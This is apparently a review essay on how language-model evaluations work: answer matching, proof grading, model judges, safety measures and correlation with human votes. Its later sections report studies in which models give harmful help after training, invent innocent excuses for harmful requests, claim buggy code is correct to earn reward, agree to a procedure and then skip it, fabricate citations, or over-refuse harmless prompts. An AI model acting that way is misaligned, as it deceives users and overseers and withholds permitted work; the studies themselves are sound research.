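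The most recent audit relied entirely on language models as judges. In November 2026, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a system that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of justified steps and certifies it if model judges accept the steps. They ran it on 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and obtained 105 certified chains over three runs. Another language model then audited each chain without the answer key. The paper's counts give the following breakdown:

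| | Answer matched the key | Answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor accepted the chain | 67 | 4 |
| Auditor rejected the chain | 25 | 9 |

The answers matched in 87.6% of cases, but the auditor accepted only 67.6% of the reasoning chains, or 61.0% under the strictest count. It found an unsupported step in 20 chains and an incorrect step in 14.

It is unclear how many of the 25 rejected chains with matching answers were unsound. The auditor received a shortened version of each chain, so the shortening may have created some of the gaps in reasoning. When Gupta and colleagues used open-weight models as auditors instead, those models accepted about 89% to 94% of the chains, which would leave no gap between answers and reasoning. The models agreed with one another on which chains to reject little more than chance would produce. No person checked any of the verdicts. The audit is therefore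 much weaker evidence than the graduate students' review, although it is a year newer.

### What a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how easily a response can reach the right answer without a valid argument. Let v be the share of responses that contain a valid argument, and assume that these always reach the right answer. Let g be the chance that any other response reaches it too. The share of matching responses that contain a valid argument is then

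v / (v + (1 − v)g).

This is the checker's precision when the standard is valid reasoning, and g is its false positive rate. The table gives the precision for a weak, a middling and a strong model.

| Chance of a match without a valid argument (g) | v = 10% | v = 40% | v = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%: a blind guess at an AIME answer from 0 to 999 | 99.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 20%: a blind guess among five options | 35.7% | 76.9% | 97.8% |
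| 67%: the rate in *Right Is Not Enough* | 14.2% | 49.9% | 93.1% |

The first row supports the usual defence of answer matching, which is that a model will almost never get a hard-to-guess answer by luck. It also explains why AIME is a better test than a multiple-choice exam.

The third row shows the limit of this defence. The graduate students judged 88 solutions unsound, but 59 of these still ended in the right answer, so g is about 67%. Blind guessing could not produce that rate on competition problems, but responses with faulty reasoning are rarely blind guesses, and many probably contain most of a correct solution. The size of the answer space therefore sets only a lower limit on g, and the real value can be hundreds of times larger.

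On one MathArena research problem, some models reached the correct answer without a complete proof. The task was to find what fraction of the points must be deleted, in the worst case, to break every loop in a network of one-way links where each point has at most four links. About 90% of attempts gave 2/5, which is wrong. The rest gave the correct answer, 3/7, and supported it with a valid seven-point network in which three points must be deleted. None of them correctly proved that no network requires deleting a larger fraction. Gemini 3 Pro cited an article that does not exist.

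The models that answered 3/7 had done real mathematical work that the others had not, so matching the correct answer was good evidence of ability. But they had solved only half the problem. Their work may be enough for someone who needs the number for a calculation, but not for a mathematician who wants to publish the result.

How often the model reasons validly (the columns) matters as much as g (the rows). Even at g = 67%, if a model reasons validly 90% of the time, a matching answer is 93% likely to rest on a valid argument. The same checker therefore becomes a better guide to reasoning as models improve.

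Repeated attempts make a lucky match more likely. Some papers report pass@N, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in N attempts. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, chance of including the right one. Mang and colleagues' small model answered about 58% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly within 1,024 attempts, but only 26.7% with reasoning that passed a check. A pass@1024 score on AIME is therefore almost no evidence of reasoning, even though a match on a single attempt is strong evidence against luck.

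### People and models as graders of proofs

Evaluators can instead ask for a proof and grade all of it, but the grader then becomes the main source of error. Ma and colleagues had five experts with competition experience grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each of the 145 problems. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores before discussion differed by more than one point 12.5% of the time.

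Ma and colleagues compared language models' scores with the experts' and found that the models graded much less reliably without a marking scheme or reference solution. With only the problem and general instructions, OpenAI's o3 was off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7 and DeepSeek-R1 by 2.84. Both were too generous, R1 by an average of 2.58 points. A marking scheme reduced R1's average error to 1.30 points, and a marking scheme with a reference solution reduced o3's to 0.96 and removed nearly all its bias. A study that relies on a model judge without these aids may therefore greatly overstate how many solutions are valid.

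Dekoninck and colleagues used a jury of three models to grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), then reviewed every solution themselves. The table compares the final grades for two models with the grades each juror would have given alone.

| Proofs by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
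| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini and Claude both overrated their own proofs by more than 11 points. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs even more, so its main problem was leniency rather than a preference for its own work. GPT-5.4 agreed with the final grades exactly. This agreement probably overstates its accuracy a little, because the human reviewers could read the jurors' explanations before deciding. For the two geometry problems, which produced pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jurors had found every error.

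Dekoninck and colleagues had also underestimated the importance of the marking schemes. A language model drafted the schemes, and the researchers heavily revised most of them before grading because some drafts were too rigid to allow small variations on a valid approach. After grading, they found that small phrasing problems had still often misled the jurors.

Research mathematics is even harder to grade. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Its first round, in early 2026, had no formal grading, and according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. For the next round, the organisers paid experts to meet for two days to review solutions. As reported in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its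 hardest math test yet*, they counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal would. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the organisers gave the final scores as ranges.

### From answers to proofs, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, models that did very well on final answers were poor at writing proofs. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading models 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. Eight models proved fewer than 40%, and DeepSeek-R1's January version proved 14%. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with almost 60%. One of those versions also judged the proofs, so it could have favored its own, but human graders largely agreed with its verdicts. When they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict, for example by failing a proof that correctly used an unfamiliar theorem.

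*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on machine-checkable proofs in abstract logic. Despite a reported score of 99.5% on AIME 2025, o4-mini was consistently in the bottom half. A near-perfect score on final answers can therefore overstate how well a model reasons elsewhere. The result doesn't show that o4-mini's AIME solutions were unsound, because the proofs require different skills from AIME.

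The USAMO, a proof competition for top American high-school students, shows how quickly this changed. The best model released before the 2025 competition scored just under 5% on it. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 problems. MathArena's results allow a comparison with the same models' scores on final-answer competitions:

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
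| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of answers with faulty reasoning. The final-answer column includes problems that MathArena chose because earlier models had failed them, which is probably why the two GPT models did better on proofs. The USAMO also has only six problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using so few to rank models.

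Even so, the table suggests that final-answer scores predict the rough order of the models but not how well they write proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers but more than 20 points behind on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly perfectly on AIME 2026 but earned less than half the marks on the USAMO proofs. By spring 2026, the gap between final-answer and proof scores on competition problems had closed for the strongest models but was still wide for others of the same generation.

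Weaker models can make up some of the difference with more computation. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a method in which MiniMax-M3 writes many candidate proofs, criticises and repairs them, and picks one through a tournament. With this method, the model scored 36 out of 42 (86%) on USAMO 2026.

First Proof extends the comparison to research problems whose solutions haven't been published, so the model can't have memorised them. According to a report in Nature, the second round, in June 2026, was the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data and formal grading by mathematicians. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system, which let the same model consult other models when stuck, solved six or seven.

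In the third round, held in October, thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for a total of $36, and an updated version of the earlier winner solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors (First Proof, 2026). With ten problems per round, chance could explain a difference of one or two but not the difference between nine and zero.

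A correct proof can still be poorly cited or poorly written. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of the winning system's responses received negative average scores for writing.

Some current models still produce convincing arguments for false statements, even though their final answers are usually right. In BrokenArXiv, a MathArena test, the model is asked to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. A response gets full marks for identifying the statement as false, two-thirds for acknowledging that it contains no proof, and nothing for claiming to prove it. In the August to October 2026 editions, Gemini 4 Argon gave the right final answer to between 82% and 88% of MathArena's research questions but scored only 40% to 54% on the false statements, below the 67% it would have scored by acknowledging every time that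 it had no proof.

GPT-6 Astra did far better. In August, it did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to false statements, and it presented all 13 of its wrong answers to the research questions as guesses. Answer matching discards that information because it gives an admitted guess and a confident false proof the same mark if both answers are wrong or both match.

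## Safety, truthfulness and process, which neither check examines

Suppose someone asks a model for a message that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, with at least 150 words and the word "urgent". A convincing scam that meets both requirements passes the constraint check, while "I can't help with that" fails it. If the only requirement were to use fewer than 100 words, the refusal would pass, but only because it is short.

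Like constraint checks, answer matching doesn't account for the purpose of a task. A dose calculation has the same correct answer whether a nurse or a poisoner asks for it. Neither method tests whether the model is honest about what it doesn't know, or whether it did the work the way the user asked.

Reading the code is enough to show that a check ignores safety, but this doesn't mean that models with high scores are less safe. To find out whether raising the score makes a model less safe, researchers have to measure its harmful behaviour before and after training.

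A program can check refusals if someone first decides which requests should be refused. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a training reward based on a function that returns 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The program compares this result with a label marking the request as harmful or harmless. This check is about as simple as a word count, but it relies on the label for all judgment about safety.

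### Harmful help after training for capability

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained the same Nvidia base model to be an assistant. The agents' instructions were to maximise the model's "quality and capabilities" and did not mention safety. The evaluation included StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. A model judge scores how much useful help each response gives, where 0 means none and higher scores are worse.

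The table compares six of the ten trained models with the base model. IFBench is a constraint check, and AIME uses answer matching.

| Model trained by | IFBench | AIME 2026 | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.0% | 3.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.7% | 20.0% | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 25.0% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24.3% | 11.2% | 34.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.7% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
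| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.7% | 10.4% | 43.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21.3% | 66.7% | 31.4 |

Neither check predicted the safety results. The models trained by Grok, Gemini and Muse improved on both checks but gave more harmful help than the base model. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra had the highest IFBench score of the ten and gave almost no harmful help. The Kimi- and Gemini-trained models had the same IFBench score, but scored 1.0 and 43.6 on StrongREJECT.

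Much of the extra harm came from the trained models' greater competence rather than a greater willingness to comply. The base model refused 61% of the harmful requests, the Grok- and Muse-trained models refused slightly more (63% and 64%), and only the Gemini-trained model refused less (54%). When the base model did not refuse, its answers were seldom useful, while the trained models could write coherent ones.

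A model can also get a low StrongREJECT score by refusing too much. The model trained by Step 5 Preview scored 0.0, but on another test it refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for Nvidia's assistant version of the base model.

In a second stage, the agents received people's votes on their models' answers and trained the models further. The MiniMax-trained model's StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its benchmark results worsened overall, with its IFBench score falling from 25.0% to 16.3%, so the rise was not a trade-off for higher benchmark scores. People nevertheless rated the model more highly. In its last round of training, the agent trained it on its own mathematics solutions that had passed a check and on answers to public chat prompts. Nobody repeated the run without the mathematics, so the cause of the rise is unknown. Over the same period, the StrongREJECT scores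 of three other models fell by 7 to 11 points.

Other safety measures moved differently. The MiniMax-trained model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, improved from 63.0 to 79.3. Its score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 82.4% to 56.9%, but 1,877 of its 5,000 answers contained no choice the scoring program could read. At least part of the fall therefore came from failed answer extraction, which also lowers mathematics scores.

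### Whether checkable rewards weaken refusals

The agents in *RSI Arena* combined several kinds of training, so their results don't show the separate effect of rewarding correct answers. Two 2025 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a checker's verdict as the training reward, come closer to isolating that effect, but their findings conflict.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. They used five sets of harmful prompts and two automatic graders, one rating harmfulness from 0 to 4 and the other giving a yes-or-no verdict. After RLVR, the average rating was almost unchanged (down 0.019), and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. In models trained instead to imitate worked solutions, the rating rose by 0.83 and the share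 by 24.8 points.

The RLVR average combines models that started from very different levels of safety. Much of the improvement came from a mathematics model with few safeguards. Before training, it gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set, and two separate training runs lowered this to 52.6% and 38.0%. A 32-billion-parameter assistant started out safer, but its rate of harmful responses to the same prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. This rise is larger than chance would explain, though the rate changed by at most 2.5 points on the four smaller sets.

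Cho and colleagues also prove that RLVR leaves safety unchanged under certain assumptions. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each type of response r by

exp(g(r)/β),

then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here g(r) is the chance that the response passes the check, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. If the safety of a response is statistically independent of its chance of passing, this reweighting does not change the average safety.

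The proof assumes that independence and also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding it for always attempting mathematics problems could therefore make it more willing to attempt harmful requests, even if none appear in training.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a large effect of this kind. Fewer than 5% of the original models' answers to the StrongREJECT prompts were harmful, compared with between 60% and 95% after training on harmless reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code. Many of these models had learned by imitation, which fits Cho and colleagues' results, but some had trained only with reinforcement learning.

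The training made the models more compliant, but they could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the prompts, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In their written reasoning, though, they often invented an innocent explanation, for example that someone asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing defences.

The two studies used different models, prompts and graders, which may explain part of the disagreement. RLVR evidently doesn't always weaken refusals, but the risk is large enough that developers should test for it each time. A few training examples may be enough to prevent it. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to one model's training data, and it then refused over 95% of harmful requests. That model had learned by imitation, so the result may not apply to RLVR.

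### Questions that have no correct answer

Declining to answer an unanswerable question is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, and the evidence against rewards based only on answer matching is more consistent for the first skill. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions with missing or contradictory information. All four became less likely to reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, gave that reply to 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

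A correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so a model maximizes its expected reward by always guessing.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" as the response to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training, and on MATH-500 it was 72% in both cases. The smallest model barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

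Training on unanswerable mathematics also carried over to other subjects. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical or scientific, so it is unclear whether the model also started to decline factual questions that it could have answered.

A model may need to correct a question instead of declining it. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) gives the example of a television factory with two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 sets a day. The question asks how many they assemble in 20 days and offers the options 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct total is 76 × 20 = 1520, so a good response points out that none of the options is right. An answer matcher that expects a letter would extract nothing from that response, and a checker for the constraint "answer with A, B, C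 or D" would fail it.

*Inverse IFEval* has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. In each type, the right response goes against habits models learn in training. One type asks for code without comments, and another asks the model to get exactly five of ten easy questions right. The hardest type overall asks the model to correct flawed questions. On the English questions of this type, o3 scored 56.7%, Claude 4 Opus 29.6% and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B 5.9%.

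Reasoning versions of Qwen3 models did better on the benchmark overall but worse at correcting flawed questions. On the flawed English questions, the version of Qwen3-235B-A22B without extended reasoning scored 34.8%, almost six times the reasoning version's score. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same pattern, as did both models in Chinese. This would be consistent with models learning to always give an answer because their training problems always have one, but the versions may differ in other ways too.

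IFEval rankings predicted these results poorly. Qwen3-235B-A22B without extended reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that all their instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. Model judges graded the responses and agreed with human experts 98% of the time. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the judge for each question type by its accuracy.

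### Claims that the checker cannot confirm

Some claims are hard to check even when they have a definite answer. For example, passing a set of tests does not prove that a program is correct, although a single failed test can prove that it has a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the effect of rewarding models for calling a program correct without checking whether it is. Their models had to choose between calling a program correct, which always earned a reward of b, and calling it buggy and supplying an input on which it fails, which earned r if the program did fail on that input.

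If a model finds a working input with probability p, then trying to do so on a buggy program earns pr on average. Calling the buggy program correct always earns b. The dishonest answer therefore pays better when

b > pr.

One of the code models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts. With r set to 1, it would get more reward by calling every buggy program correct if the reward for that answer were above 0.735.

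In experiments with code, logic problems and school mathematics, no model ended up giving dishonest or evasive answers almost every time if honest attempts initially earned more reward on average. When honest attempts initially earned less, many models did end up this way, though some improved at the task fast enough to remain honest. On one logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the correct answer from the internal activity of a model that had stopped giving it. Raising the reward for finding bugs too far caused the opposite problem, and two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

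Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked claims, so their experiments don't measure how often developers do this. The experiments do show that the size of a reward can determine whether a model is truthful, even when the checker correctly judges the evidence it receives.

### Instructions about how to do the work

A user may also care how a model reached its result. An auditor who must confirm that someone examined every file might tell a model to "open each file individually" and not to use scripts. The model could promise this, then process fifty files with a single command and return a summary that looks the same as one from a careful reading. A constraint checker or an answer matcher that receives only the summary can't detect the difference.

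*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions by comparing what they wrote with logs of the tools they used. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model agrees to a procedure minus the share in which it follows that procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also never complied under the default conditions.

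With only ten sessions per model, a model that followed the instruction as often as about 26% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all ten. All six models are also old by late 2026, so the figures may not describe current ones. Still, the consistent results across 60 sessions clearly show that these models usually ignored the instruction.

Compliance depended on the task. Models followed 97% of instructions to keep an audit trail, but only 4% of instructions to mask personal information and none to read files individually. Shin attributes this to training that rewards models for explaining themselves but not for following a procedure that leaves no trace in the text. When Shin removed the tools that let a model delegate the reading, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from 0% to 75%, so the models had been able to follow it.

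Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues that no reader could do so reliably, and bases this on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let A be the model's actions, T its text and J any judgment based only on that text. The theorem states that

I(A; J) ≤ I(A; T),

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. A judgment can't contain more information about the actions than the text does, but the text may still contain some. If a summary misses an obvious error in the fortieth file, for instance, the reader has reason to suspect that the model did not read it.

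A program with access to the tool log could check this kind of instruction by counting fifty separate file-reading commands, which is no harder than counting words. The count would not show that the model used what it read, so Shin also planted errors in the files and tested whether the models found them.

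## Whether the scores agree with human judgment and success at real tasks

People use benchmark scores to answer three different questions, and a correlation with human votes doesn't settle all of them because each requires different data. Someone comparing models on a leaderboard needs to know whether the benchmark puts them in the same order as people do, which requires human ratings of whole models. A developer who samples several responses and keeps one that passes a check needs to know whether the check picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, which requires votes on pairs of responses. A buyer needs to know whether a model with a higher score will complete more of the buyer's tasks, which requires records of finished and failed work.

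### Ranking models

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in two rankings of n models, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Human rankings of models often come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared the site's April 2025 ranking of 23 models with the rankings from several automatic benchmarks. IFEval's loose score correlated with the human ranking at 0.919, and its strict score at 0.880. Arena-Hard, in which a strong model compares whole responses to difficult user requests, reached 0.905, and the similar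 AlpacaEval only 0.761. IFEval's format checks therefore ranked these models about as well as Arena-Hard and better than AlpacaEval, although both cost far more to run.

Older figures for mathematics are lower. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, found correlations with Chatbot Arena of 0.78 for GSM8K and 0.50 for MATH. GSM8K and MATH had a correlation of 0.66 with each other, so GSM8K agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's voters than with MATH. However, the scores came from several public leaderboards, and each comparison covers a different set of models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, used only nine models and found correlations of 0.56 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 0.37 for the science questions in GPQA, and −0.15 for the Open LLM Leaderboard's average.

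The most recent figures come from Huang and colleagues' *RSI Arena*, the October 2026 experiment in which ten AI agents each trained the same Nvidia base model. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. People then compared the ten trained models, some of them at a language modelling conference in San Francisco and others online. A visitor wrote a question, or drew one from a bank, and voted on answers from two unnamed models. After excluding votes cast too quickly and conversations that used web search, Huang and colleagues had 795 votes. They converted these into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

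1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes.

The table shows how closely several benchmarks matched the ratings. Huang and colleagues report every figure except IFBench's, which can be calculated from the scores and ratings they give.

| Benchmark | Subject | Grading | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
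| WildBench | Chat requests | Model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | Model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Tests of the code | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Answer matching | 0.77 |
| IFBench | Constraints added to requests | Constraint checks | 0.57 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | Answer matching | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | Answer matching | −0.30 |

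With ten models, a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is above about 0.65 or below about -0.65. The correlation for IFBench and both correlations for competition mathematics fall between those values.

GPQA and AIME both use answer matching, so the grading method can't explain why one agrees with the voters and the other doesn't. The subject probably matters more. Mathematics made up 12% of the visitors' questions that a language model could categorize, and probably few visitors asked olympiad problems. GPQA's correlation is also partly due to formatting. Its grading program requires a final line beginning "Answer:", which the models trained by Step 5 Preview and Muse Spark 1.3 usually omitted. Those two models scored 2.3% and 10.3%, and people also rated them near the bottom. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.64.

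The Muse-trained model had by far the best AIME score, 66.7%, but the voters placed it ninth of ten. One reason is that the two evaluations set different token limits. On AIME the model could write up to 32,768 tokens, and its correct solutions contained a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. In the voting, each answer was limited to 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning. In 8.6% of the model's answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the software had to ask for a final answer. The disagreement therefore reflects how Huang and colleagues served the model as well as what people value.

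### Why the correlations differ

The high correlation for IFEval and the low ones for competition mathematics can all be accurate, partly because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything. If a general ability raises both a model's IFEval score and its popularity with voters, the two will rise together across a wide range of models, even if voters don't care about commas or word counts.

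In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Model rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability.

Desai and colleagues found the same overlap in responses to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, then used the estimates to predict answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Estimating separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning and 0.011 when one tested reasoning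 and the other knowledge. This comparison provides no evidence that reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities. They did not remove the effect of general ability, but suggest doing so in future work.

Partial correlation is one way to remove it. If x is the benchmark score, y the human rating and g general ability, the correlation between x and y among models of equal ability is

(r_xy − r_xg·r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

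Suppose that x and y have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and that each has a correlation of 0.95 with general ability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, would be (0.90 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²), or about −0.03. General ability would therefore account for the correlation between x and y.

Liu and colleagues report a result that might count against this explanation. When they averaged each model's IFEval rank with its rank from a GPT-4o judge, the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.958, from 0.911 for the judge alone. IFEval ranks may contain information about people's preferences that the judge's ranks lack. But averaging two imperfect measures of the same general ability would also cancel some of their errors and raise the correlation, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

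In Liu and colleagues' study, IFEval was good at separating weak models from strong ones but poor at ordering the strong ones, and most buyers are choosing among strong models. The eleven models that people ranked highest had IFEval scores between 83.8% and 92.2%, and the correlation between their IFEval scores and the human votes, calculated from the printed scores, is only 0.34. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models but tied for sixth place with the voters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth with the voters and ninth of the eleven on IFEval. Among the other twelve models, whose IFEval scores ran from 56.5% to 84.1%, the correlation is 0.83.

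Automatic rankings that use model judges have the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the rankings' agreement with human voters fell sharply for pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. The comparison left out pairs too close for the human votes to separate.

*RSI Arena* also compares relatively similar models, since all ten started from the same base model. Their scores were especially close on AIME, where nine of the ten scored 20% or less and three of those scored zero, so most of the ranking depends on a few problems.

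The correlations are also uncertain because each covers few models. Liu and colleagues' correlation of 0.919 over 23 models has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.97. Over ten models, the interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.9 for IFBench's correlation of 0.57 and −0.6 to 0.7 for AIME's 0.10. Removing just the Muse-trained model would raise the AIME correlation to 0.45. The three studies from 2024 and 2025 are therefore hard to compare with *RSI Arena*, and the low correlations for AIME and HMMT don't show that skill at mathematics makes a model less popular.

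IFBench scores may nevertheless track general ability less closely than IFEval scores do. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that progress on IFBench had been uneven and that new frontier models did not always do well on it. If IFBench does track general ability less closely, its scores should agree less well with rankings that depend mostly on general ability, including rankings by popular vote. A low correlation with those rankings, like IFBench's disagreement with Artificial Analysis' overall index, would not by itself show whether what IFBench measures is useful.

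### Choosing between two responses

A benchmark that ranks models correctly can still give the worse of two responses a higher score. In this invented example, five models each write 100 responses to prompts with constraints, and people rate each response from 1 to 10.

| Model | Share that passes the check | Average rating when it passes | Average rating when it fails | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
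| A | 50% | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 60% | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| C | 70% | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| D | 80% | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |
| E | 90% | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |

The pass rates and overall ratings put the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Yet for every model, the responses that pass are rated lower on average than those that fail. A developer who took ten responses from model E and kept only those that passed would lower the average quality of the set. Pooling all 500 responses would not show this clearly, because the average rating is 5.29 for passing responses and 5.33 for failing ones.

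Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the better models write better responses and also pass more checks, while obeying a constraint lowers judged quality by one point for every model. Real constraints may lower it by more, by less or not at all. The GPT-4.1 ratings that Pyatkin and colleagues collected pointed in different directions for different models. Across frontier models, high compliance went with low judged quality, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

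For model judges too, Gao and colleagues found that success at choosing the better of two responses did not always predict how well a judge ranked models. Errors on single responses can cancel out over hundreds of comparisons if they affect all models equally. But a judge with a small bias towards one developer's style tends to favour that developer's models throughout, so it can be right about most responses and still put two models of similar quality in the wrong order.

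To test constraint checks directly, researchers could take two responses from the same model to the same prompt, one that passes and one that fails, and ask people which they would rather receive. The studies by Liu, Ni and Huang and their colleagues don't make this comparison, because they compare checker scores with ratings of whole models. Answer matching should do well on such a test when the user wants a number, because a correct answer is nearly always more useful than a wrong one. If both answers are correct, answer matching doesn't measure which explanation a student would find easier to follow.

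### When the benchmarks and the votes moved apart

A developer deciding whether to release a new version of a model needs to know whether a higher score means users will notice an improvement. The second stage of *RSI Arena* tested this. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the questions, answers and votes from the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, then three more days to improve the model. They measured the results with the same 20 benchmarks and a new round of voting.

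To combine benchmarks with different scales, they expressed each score as a share of the distance between the untrained base model and Nvidia's own assistant version:

100 × (model's score − base score) / (assistant's score − base score).

A model's benchmark progress is the median of this figure over 12 capability benchmarks. Nvidia's assistant was also included in both rounds of voting, so the change in a model's rating relative to the assistant's shows whether people liked the model more than before.

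| Model trained by | Change in human rating | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | 342 → 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 0 | 394 → 468 |

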